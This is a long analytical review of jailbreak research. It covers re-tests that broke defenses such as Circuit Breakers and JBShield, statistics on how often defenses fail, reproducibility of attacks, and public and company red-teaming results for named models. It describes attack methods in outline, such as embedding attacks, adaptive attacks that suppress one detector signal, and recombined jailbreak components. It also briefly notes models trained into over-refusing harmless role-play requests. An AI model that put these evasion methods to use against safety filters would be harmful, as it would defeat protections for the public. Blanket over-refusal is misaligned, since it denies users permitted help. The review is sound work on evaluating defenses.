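One of the ten conditions was an embedding attack, in which the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This gives much finer control than typing words, but the attack appeared to succeed only 15.7 percent of the time on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these low rates suspicious because, in image research, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Athalye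 and colleagues had listed a failure to do so among their warning signs. In July 2024, a month after the original paper, Schwinn and Geisler reran the attack with a different optimizer, a more sensible starting text and more responses per request.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
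| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

Some of the last increase comes from more attempts. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample by hand and found one harmless response that the judge had flagged as harmful, but the model had also given harmful responses to the same request.

The re-test disproved a narrower claim than its 100 percent success rate might suggest. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without Circuit Breakers, so the result doesn't show that the defense was worse than others. The attack requires a copy of the model's parameters, so someone using a closed model through a chat window couldn't run it, and both teams call it unrealistically strong in most settings.

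Evidence about ordinary prompts came more slowly. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned that outsiders were already finding jailbreaks by hand. Thompson and Sklar published *Breaking Circuit Breakers* as a web post in 2024, and *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) cites it. In October 2025, 16 months after the original paper, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100 percent success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. That result weakened the original claim more because the attack worked through the prompt text.

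### JBShield and its replacement

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that measures two signals in a model's activations. One is strong when a request is harmful, and the other when a prompt contains a jailbreak. If both signals are above a threshold, JBShield flags the prompt, then amplifies the first signal and weakens the second to make the model treat the request as harmful again. In tests with nine attacks on five models, the average attack success rate fell from 61 to 2 percent.

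The evaluation was better than most. For five of the nine attacks, the team generated new jailbreaks against the defended model instead of reusing old ones. They also altered GCG to interfere with the two signals, and reported that this version had a success rate of zero on Llama-3-8B. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, accepted the paper.

Derya and Sunar re-examined that result of zero in May 2026, 15 months after the preprint. They note that the JBShield paper doesn't describe its adaptive attack in detail and that no code for the attack was public, so they designed their own in stages. Their first version tried only to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, and it succeeded at most 6.1 percent of the time. Stopping there would have roughly confirmed the original result. A version that targeted only the detector reached 50 percent, and one that combined the two aims reached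 53.4 percent. When JBShield adjusted the activations as well as flagging prompts, the combined attack succeeded 30.7 percent of the time.

These percentages leave out requests for which the search didn't produce a candidate prompt. Counting all 100 requests, the attack beat the detector on 47 and the adjusted model on 27. The attack still worked when Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield's thresholds with 10 to 50 examples, with success rates against the detector ranging from 43.6 to 64.1 percent. They blame the rule that both signals must be strong for JBShield to detect an attack, since an attacker has to suppress only one of them.

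Their replacement, RTV, held their best adaptive attack to a 7 percent success rate. It caught all 164 prompts they had generated to attack JBShield when its threshold allowed 5 percent false alarms, and 81 percent of them when it allowed 1 percent. RTV did worse than JBShield on three of the nine older attacks, and detected 58 percent of PAIR prompts compared with JBShield's 77 percent. This is partly because JBShield learns from 30 examples of each attack, while RTV needs none.

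No outside researchers seem to have attacked RTV yet. Derya and Sunar tested it on one model and planned to release the code only after peer review, so anyone wanting to attack it sooner would have had to rebuild it from the paper. They also left testing it against embedding attacks for later, although other researchers had already used such attacks to evade detectors that rely on the same statistical method. They say it is an open question whether RTV would do better.

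A month later, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) proposed a detector that follows a prompt through every layer of the model, and argued that detectors that read a fixed set of layers are brittle. This criticism would apply to RTV, which reads three fixed layers, but only an attack on RTV could show whether the criticism is right.

### What break rate the evidence supports

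Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses out of 12. Suppose the 12 were a random sample, and that the team could break a share p of all published defenses. The chance of breaking 12 in a row would be p¹². The 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

On these assumptions, at least 78 percent of defenses would fall to such a team. But most of the 12 were designed to stop prompt injection, and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were built mainly against jailbreaks. Two out of two gives

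p = 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.22.

That is a very weak bound. If only half of all jailbreak defenses were breakable, a team that picked two at random would still break both a quarter of the time. Adding JBShield would raise the bound to 37 percent, but it would be counted only because the attack on it worked, and Derya and Sunar might not have published a failed attack.

The figure also depends on what counts as broken. The 12 include PIGuard, which still stopped 29 percent of attacks. If a defense counts as broken only when it lets through at least 90 percent of attacks, about nine of the 12 qualify, and the lower bound falls from 78 to about 47 percent.

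None of these samples was random. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defenses that used a wide range of techniques. Well-known defenses may be better than average because reviewers and other researchers have examined them, in which case obscure defenses would break even more often. But a defense may also be well known because its paper reported an attack success rate near zero, which is easiest to get from a weak test. In that case, obscure defenses would break less often.

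A defense is harder to prove wrong when its code and models aren't released, so some defenses may remain unbroken simply because nobody else can run them. Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for releasing their code and trained models, which made the re-test much less work. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all 13 defenses they examined.

Attackers presumably also prefer targets they expect to beat, and they have little reason to write up a failure. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this by reporting every defense they initially selected. The audit of ICLR 2018 avoids most of the problem because it covered every defense of its kind at one conference. Its result, seven out of nine, is also 78 percent, but it describes image classifiers in 2018.

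Several of these studies also excluded the defenses most likely to hold. Athalye and colleagues left out defenses with proofs, and Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs. The high break rates therefore apply to defenses without security guarantees, which include nearly all published jailbreak defenses. If only its authors have tested such a defense, there is good reason to expect a capable outside team to break it, but the published record is not enough to estimate the probability.

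The number of known breaks is no better as an estimate. Mia and colleagues' survey found 63 distinct jailbreak defenses. RPO, Circuit Breakers and JBShield would make up 5 percent of that number, but that doesn't show the other 95 percent work. Although JBShield's code was public, the defense went 15 months before Derya and Sunar published their attack, and it would have counted as unbroken for most of that time.

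### Defenses that survived

The clearest survivor is adversarial training for image classifiers, which repeatedly generates attacks on a model and trains the model to resist them. Athalye and colleagues attacked a version by Madry and colleagues and couldn't disprove the claims made for it. The model still classified 47 percent of manipulated images correctly, while five of the seven broken defenses fell to 5 percent or less. The other survivor, a variant of adversarial training, classified only 15 percent correctly, even though the changes to the images were smaller. A defense could therefore survive the audit and still fail on more than half of the manipulated images.

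A jailbreak defense with a comparable record is hard to find. RTV and RETA, the defense against prompt injection from He and colleagues, have passed only their inventors' tests. The filter that checks responses for stored secrets solves a much narrower problem. The 12-defense study didn't include CaMeL, so it doesn't show that CaMeL would have survived those attacks.

Some defenses may have withstood attacks that nobody has written about. A researcher who spends a month failing to break a defense has learned something useful, but a reader can't easily tell whether the defense was strong or the researcher missed something. Tramèr and colleagues criticize earlier papers on broken defenses for showing only the attack that finally worked, and describe their own false starts so that others can learn from them. Publishing a failed attempt, with the methods tried and the computation used, would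 be more useful than publishing nothing. If several capable teams published such reports about the same defense, readers would have some reason to trust it.

### What happens to the paper after a break

When a published defense is broken, the original paper usually stays unchanged. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction. Authors can withdraw a paper but rarely do, even when they admit a mistake. ICLR allows public comments, though few people read them.

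Circuit Breakers followed this pattern. Zou and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS on December 13, 2024, five months after the re-test. The conference's page for the paper links to a project page, the paper, a poster and the reviews, but not to the re-test. The abstract in the proceedings opens with the same account of the method as the June preprint. None of this suggests that Zou and colleagues were hiding anything, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the evaluation.

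There seems to be no published count of how many later papers still cite Circuit Breakers or JBShield as effective. Researchers who work on similar defenses know about the problem. Derya and Sunar cite the Circuit Breakers re-test as a reason to attack their own defense, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* cites both the re-test and Thompson and Sklar's post. Someone choosing a defense for a product is less likely to come across the re-test or the post.

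Examples from other parts of machine learning show that corrections may get little attention. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique that has 2 percent as many citations as the famous paper on adversarial examples it criticizes. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results couldn't be reproduced. Citation counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since people have more reasons to cite a famous paper than a critique of it.

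Large audits have appeared at major conferences, the 2018 audit at ICML and the 2020 one at NeurIPS, though the 2017 audit appeared at a workshop. Re-tests of a single language-model defense have been published less formally. Schwinn and Geisler posted a short report as a preprint, and Thompson and Sklar used a website. These are only a handful of cases, but the difference makes sense, because a conference reviewer looking for novelty will find little in a re-test that changes three settings of a known attack, even if it overturns a prominent claim.

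Some papers can't be refuted because they don't claim anything definite. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini's complaint that InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, was presented as private without a definition of the word. Calling a jailbreak defense robust is equally indefinite if no attacker or budget is specified. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, published a success rate for a specific attack with code that others could run, so Schwinn and Geisler could show within weeks that the reported rate was too low.

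### The proposed refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to accept critiques of earlier work as a separate category of paper. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim of an influential paper, and tries to improve the scientific record. Researchers whose paper is criticized would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to that paper. Schaeffer and colleagues see a precedent in NeurIPS's track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference created because such papers did badly under its ordinary criteria.

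They don't think stricter initial review would be enough. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and its unpaid reviewers have a few weeks to read them. Finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. Derya and Sunar's work supports this, since a reviewer would have had to design three attacks to find what was wrong with JBShield.

One objection is that conferences already publish important critiques, and have even given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques have a harder time in review, because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few are connected to its authors. They admit their evidence is mostly anecdotal. The audits by Athalye and Tramèr count against this claim to some extent, but both covered many defenses at once and offered general lessons. An indifferent reviewer has much less reason to accept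 a re-test of one defense.

The track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps aimed at well-known researchers. The proposed criteria would exclude papers that only quibble over details or credit, and the original authors would have a right to respond. These safeguards would work only if reviewers enforced the criteria, and the reviewers would come from the same overworked pool.

A refutation can also be wrong. After Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published the image defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere, another team reported that it wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues use this case to argue for several rounds of exchange between critics, authors and reviewers. They add that without a formal process, such disputes end up on social media, where an author's following can matter more than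 the evidence.

The track would give researchers a respectable place to publish short re-tests of jailbreak defenses and make those re-tests easier to find, but it would do less to show how often defenses fail. Reviewers would favor critiques that address influential papers and change people's minds, so obscure defenses would still go untested, and a careful attack that failed would have little chance of acceptance. Schaeffer and colleagues would also welcome studies that only check whether a result can be reproduced, but the same criteria would disadvantage a study that confirmed a defense. To estimate how often defenses are broken, researchers would need to choose defenses before attacking them, ideally at random, and publish every outcome.

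## Whether published results can be reproduced and compared

TAP, a 2023 attack that searches a branching tree of prompts, had a published success rate of 94 percent against GPT-4o. When Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild it and run it with matching settings, the rebuilt version succeeded 86 percent of the time against GPT-4o and never against the newer GPT-5.1.

Researchers can reproduce a published success rate under the paper's own settings and still find that it doesn't hold on newer models, or when they test every attack on the same requests with the same judge. This can happen even if the original paper made no mistakes.

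### Rebuilding attacks from their papers

Fang and colleagues' system, Jailbreak Foundry, divides the work among three agents. One turns the paper into a detailed plan, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with official code and eight from the paper's text alone. For each attack, the team picked one result from the paper's main table, usually on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and tried to match its requests, target model, attack settings and judge.

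On average, the rebuilt attacks scored only 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported, because high and low results cancel out. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10. If an attack paper claims to beat the best earlier method by about five points, that difference could come entirely from how researchers implemented and ran the two attacks.

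The average also combines two groups with different results:

| How the agents rebuilt the attack | Attacks | Mean gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| With official code | 22 | +2.0 | −16.0 to +20.0 |
| From the paper's text alone | 8 | −4.5 | −11.8 to +2.0 |
| All | 30 | +0.26 | −16.0 to +20.0 |

These are different attacks, so the table alone doesn't show that missing code caused the lower scores. A smaller experiment gives better evidence because the team rebuilt the same five attacks twice, once from the text and once with the code. The average success rate was 66.5 percent from the text and 86.3 percent with the code, compared with the 77.0 percent average reported in the papers. For one complicated multi-turn attack, the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points. Papers often omit default settings, rules for retrying and the exact format of the model's output, so an agent working from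 the text has to guess them. The five included the attacks with the largest positive gaps, so the code probably helps less in a typical case.

Another reason to treat the near-zero mean as weak evidence is that low-scoring attacks got an extra round of repair. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published figure, another agent looked for the cause and patched the code, and the system kept the patch unless it lowered the score. This round reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall mean would have been about 1.7 points lower (6 × 8.6 / 30), or roughly −1.5.

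That is still a small gap, but the rule gave extra rounds only to attacks that scored too low. Four attacks scored between 13 and 20 points too high, and none of them got an extra round. Fang and colleagues explain that the most extreme of these retries more persistently than the original, which makes it a stronger attack but a less faithful copy. In the average, an improved attack like this offsets one that the agents rebuilt badly.

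The team also excluded papers that didn't report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, as well as attacks such as GCG that need access to a model's internals. The results are therefore weak evidence about papers with their own test sets, which may be harder to reproduce. Some published success rates were near 100 percent, so those rebuilt attacks had almost no room to score higher. A rebuilt attack can also match the published rate by luck, so comparing the programs is a better check. The team did this by hand for four attacks and found no change to the central method in any.

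In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they couldn't reproduce some published success rates, but they don't say how many. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, newer target models and attacks tuned to one particular model. Some of the original results could therefore still be correct.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

In their second test, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models. The requests came from AdvBench, and GPT-4o was the only judge. The average success rate was 78.8 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5 percent on GPT-4o and 71.4 percent on Qwen3-14B. It was much lower on GPT-5.1, at 29.5 percent, and on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, at 9.1 percent.

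These averages make the stronger models look safer than they are. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94 percent of the time. Half of the attacks failed completely on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82 percent of requests. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best, so the highest success rate against a model is usually more relevant than the average.

Which attack looks best also depends heavily on the target model. The one that reached 94 percent on GPT-5.1 succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B and never on GPT-OSS-120B. Testing it on only one of these models would have given a misleading idea of the other two. Still, 20 of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models, so many work beyond their original target.

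Some settings differed between attacks, because each attack used the number of attempts and other parameters from its own paper. PAIR also used far more tokens per request than some attacks with similar success rates. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for ranking attacks.

### What the share of reused code measures

Fang and colleagues report that on average 82.5 percent of the code needed to run an attack was shared code from their framework. It would be easy to read this as evidence that most jailbreaks are copies of each other. But the shared part is a fixed block of 2,014 lines that handles jobs such as sending prompts to models and recording the replies. For each attack, the calculation is

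reused share = 2,014 / (2,014 + lines written for that attack).

DeepInception needed 101 lines of its own, so its share is 95 percent. An attack with 1,385 lines has a share of 59 percent. A completely original attack written in 101 lines would also have a share of 95 percent, and a copy of an old attack would have a lower share if it were written in more lines.

The figure does show that adding an attack takes little new code once the framework exists, which makes a large collection easier to maintain. To measure novelty, researchers would have to compare the code specific to each attack. That code can be very short. The core of DeepInception, for example, is 18 lines in both the original and the rebuilt version.

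### Shared benchmarks from AdvBench to JailbreakRadar

AdvBench appeared in 2023 alongside GCG and gave researchers a common list of harmful requests. Originally, an attack counted as successful if the model's response contained no stock refusal phrases. Researchers later kept using the list but chose their own subsets, judges and numbers of attempts, so two papers' AdvBench results might not be comparable.

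HarmBench (2024) provided a trained classifier as a judge and a common framework for testing automated attacks and models' refusals. JailbreakBench, from the same year, standardized more of the procedure, including the system prompts, the chat templates and what the attacker is assumed to know. It also required submitters to publish their jailbreak prompts so that others could check them. Each benchmark made its own results easier to compare, but the two use different requests and judges, so a score on one can't be compared with a score on the other. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench covered only four models and gave little reason for choosing them.

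In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues concentrated on attacks, comparing 17 of them under common conditions, and also tested attacks against eight defenses. An earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covered eight models and found that no defense stopped every attack. It also found that results varied widely between models, with a popular hand-written prompt from the web succeeding 99 percent of the time on Vicuna and almost never on Llama 3.

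On Llama 3, the attacks had an average success rate of 29 percent, compared with 39 percent for the plain questions. Some of the questions weren't really forbidden, which explains the high rate for the plain versions. The model may have refused the same questions when an attack made them look suspicious. Without the plain questions for comparison, the 29 percent would have looked like the effect of the attacks.

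### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak test in October 2026. It builds the comparison with plain requests into its main score. The test sends each request once as written and again inside various jailbreaks, then calculates

resilience gap = safe responses to plain requests − safe responses under attack,

with both terms as percentages. Maple and colleagues define a safe response by the standard of an existing MLCommons safety benchmark, so they didn't write a new definition of harm to suit the jailbreak study. They also had a rule for choosing models. They took the most downloaded open-weight chat models that met their conditions, with at most one from each company in each of two size classes.

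The first full run covered eight models, 264 requests and 11 attacks. The rate of unsafe responses rose 7.57 points, from 11.08 percent on plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. The average increase for the three smaller models was about 21 points. Three of the five larger models gave unsafe responses less often under attack than on plain requests. These models may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have missed harmful answers in unusual formats. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

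The absolute rates are also uncertain. The judge wrongly flagged as unsafe 37.9 percent of the safe responses in a set labeled by people. At that error rate, a perfectly safe model would have scored about 38 percent unsafe on the benchmark, twice the rate that the team measured under attack. The labeled responses were presumably much harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rate to correct the results.

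Version 0.5 of the same benchmark had reported a gap of 19.8 points. MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions, so the fall to 7.57 points doesn't show that models became safer. To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run some of the old test unchanged alongside the new one.

### Paper2Skill

Like the work of Fang and colleagues, *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) aims to reduce the labor of adding new attacks, but it does so without writing a separate program for each one. The system turns a paper into a structured description of the method, with links to the passages that support each step. An LLM then reads the description and writes test prompts for particular requests.

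This meant each description took only about 33,000 tokens to produce, compared with 3.86 million for an attack in Jailbreak Foundry. But most of the token use comes later, since writing the prompts for a single test took about 70,000 tokens. The system also prepares every message in advance, so it can't fully reproduce attacks that depend on revising a prompt after each reply.

Wu and colleagues compared the success rates of six of their rebuilt attacks with those in the original papers. The rebuilt attacks averaged 72.65 percent, against 72.86 percent in the papers. But the individual gaps ranged from −34 to +37.5 points, and their average size was 16.7 points, about three times as large as in Jailbreak Foundry. The team ran each attack once and acknowledges that the close averages don't show that the attacks are equivalent. A modern LLM may also write better prompts than the original method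 did, in which case a high success rate would be partly due to the LLM.

In a larger test, *Paper2Skill* ran 30 attacks on three recent models with a single judge. The success rate was 90.56 percent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.25 percent on GPT-5.5 and 11.44 percent on Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the three models with a negative gap in the MLCommons test. Both results could be correct, because the MLCommons attacks are single messages while 21 of the 30 in *Paper2Skill* are conversations, and the two studies used different requests and judges. Someone choosing a model would still get opposite impressions from two benchmarks published about a month apart.

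### Old attacks on newer models

Researchers can test an old attack on a new model by sending it the jailbreak prompts that worked before, or by running the whole method again with the new model as its target. Xu and colleagues measure the first with a transfer ratio,

transfer ratio = success rate on the new model / success rate on the original model.

A benchmark that reuses stored prompts instead of rerunning the attack can miss most of a model's weakness to it. In Chu and colleagues' tests, an attack called LAA, which randomly varies the end of a prompt until it works, succeeded every time on Vicuna. The prompts it found for Vicuna worked only 21 percent of the time on Llama 2, but when the team ran LAA afresh on Llama 2, it succeeded 88 percent of the time.

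Older attacks may no longer work when researchers rerun them on a newer model. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) compared a new attack with older ones in May 2026 and later repeated the comparison on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the repeat, four older attacks failed on all 50 requests taken from AdvBench, and the new attack worked much less often than it had in May. On a second benchmark, OpenAI's service blocked some of the older attacks before they reached the model, so those results describe the whole system and not the model alone.

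But a newer model isn't always more robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two families of attack on three of Anthropic's models. The attacks succeeded in 5.76 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fixed templates almost never worked on the two models they were used against, but an adaptive tree search succeeded in 5 to 9 percent of attempts on each of the three. These are rates per attempt, so the share of requests that eventually got a harmful answer could be considerably higher.

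### How a benchmark ages

A jailbreak benchmark goes out of date when nobody adds new attacks, which automated collections such as Jailbreak Foundry can help prevent. But a benchmark also loses value when developers train models on its contents, and regularly adding public attacks doesn't solve that problem.

Once a benchmark's requests and jailbreak prompts are public, a company may include them in refusal training, or they may enter the training data with other text from the web. The model then refuses those prompts and its score improves. The score is the same whether the model has learned to resist a whole type of attack or only the benchmark's examples. Researchers can tell which by testing the model on new requests and new versions of the same attacks. If it fails much more often on these, the old score overstated its resistance.

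A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including a harmless question in a role-play wrapper. The attack success rate then falls, but the model becomes less useful to people who write fiction or unusual prompts. Testing it on harmless requests in the same wrappers would reveal this. Public judges have a related weakness, because a developer can adjust a model until the judge rates its answers as safe.

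Maple and colleagues keep their attacks, finished prompts and judge settings secret for these reasons. This protection is incomplete because the plain requests came from a public set of about 12,000. A model trained on that set might refuse the plain versions unusually often, which would lower its baseline and make the resilience gap look larger. They plan to draw future requests from a private set.

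Because MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, outsiders can't rerun them and have to rely on the organization's own account or on an approved auditor. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack programs. JailbreakBench, by contrast, made publishing the prompts a condition of submission so that anyone could repeat a result. MLCommons could publish its attacks once a newer set has replaced them, which would let other researchers check old results without spoiling the current test.

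### The risk from runnable collections

Releasing an old attack set could still help people misuse models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this danger, call for responsible release practices, and make their code public. Usable code already existed for 22 of their 30 attacks. For the other eight, the team had found only written descriptions, and the agents produced working programs.

The full collection may be more useful to an attacker than any single attack in it. Since the best attack varies widely between models, someone with little expertise could run all 30 attacks on a chosen target and keep whatever worked. Developers can do the same before releasing a model, and they have more to gain from a complete list because they need to find every weakness. Withholding the code also offers less protection now that an agent can rebuild an attack from a paper in about half an hour.

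Maple and colleagues assess each release by whether it would substantially reduce the skill or effort needed for misuse, and by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They withhold each model's results by hazard category, partly because the judge's errors make those results unreliable. They consider disclosure especially risky when an attack works on open-weight models, because a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

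## What can be learned about closed commercial models

Outsiders can access a closed model only through the company's service, and the company decides how much to tell them about the system behind it.

### What an outsider can't see

The system behind a model's name can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it after a US government order on June 12, and brought it back on July 1. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the jailbreak that had led to the order was no longer a problem by then. A researcher who tested "Claude Fable 5" in June and another who tested it in July could therefore get different results without either making a mistake.

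A closed model's resistance to attacks also depends on its settings. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 closed models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which can run with or without reasoning. Multi-turn attacks on it succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with reasoning on. Someone using an app built on that model can't see which setting the developer chose.

A company may also run filters on the prompt, the model's reasoning and the answer. When a request fails, the user often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. Sometimes a different model answers. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and passed it to Opus, another Anthropic model. He got a notice of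 the switch, but without one, a researcher could easily have scored Opus's answer as Fable 5's.

An attack that stops working is also hard to interpret. Suppose a published attack fails ten times in a row. If it used to succeed on 80 percent of attempts, the probability of ten failures by chance is about 1 in 10 million (0.2¹⁰), so something has almost certainly changed. If it used to succeed on 20 percent, the probability is 11 percent (0.8¹⁰), and the attack may work as well as ever. This calculation requires the success rate per attempt, but many papers report only the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within some number of attempts. Even when something has clearly changed, the researcher can't tell whether the company retrained the model, added a filter or flagged the account.

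An attack success rate for a closed model applies to one system, in one configuration, during particular weeks. Readers need the dates, the settings and the number of attempts to interpret it later. Once the company replaces that system, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

A company can test its own system with full knowledge of how it works. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such tests of two filters, one for a model's inputs and one for its outputs. Anthropic wrote a list of principles separating allowed from forbidden content, used Claude to generate examples of both, and trained the filters on those examples.

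Anthropic first offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

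The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It tested this version with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated, which succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percent, an increase that could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But people had spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and Anthropic had initially tested the new version only on a fixed set of prompts.

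Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, and challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had used a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to feed in parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

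The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who gave up, so they don't show how long the successful jailbreak took. The number of participants, 339, is also the number who passed the first question, which suggests that Anthropic didn't count people who tried but passed none.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate people who kept setting them off. The grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 percent of all submissions.

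Anthropic moved this work to an invite-only program for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a successor system and thank FAR.AI and the British and US government testers for attacking versions of it. Their acknowledgment doesn't include what each of them found.

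Filters like these are also harder for independent researchers to study. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that an attacker learns only whether the system flagged a prompt, which is too little information for many published attack programs to work. The few successful attacks on Anthropic's classifiers reported earlier had relied on human effort.

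### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compared four companies' flagship models using the same set of attacks. The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as role-play scenarios and text encodings, and recombined them. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

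Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per area. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 more, and used all 72 for those that passed again. They called a combination universal in an area if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and covered enough items on a checklist.

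| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Average spend per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 | $102 to $206; over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 | $307 to $581; over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |
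| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline that two models were jailbroken for under $300 each is based on the average spend, which is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be slight variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, tests the promising ones thoroughly and stops at the first success. This estimate corrects for near-duplicates and puts the cost of jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro above $300 in every area. The two methods differ most on cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, where the average spend was $24 and the estimate for a single attacker was $206.

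Both figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, so an attacker with the expert's experience might need only one or two tries.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one finding by describing a $58 attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area. In the technical report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and the team found no universal jailbreak in biology.

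The $14,200 in the table is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding a combination that works, not the amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random picks would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 3 combinations in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least about 330 on average. The $14,200 is the cost of those attempts.

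This leaves room for more than 300,000 jailbreaks, since Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations at over 100 million and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000. The report also gives the same figure, $14,200, for every model and area without a success, even though its formula includes each model's prices, so the figure can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

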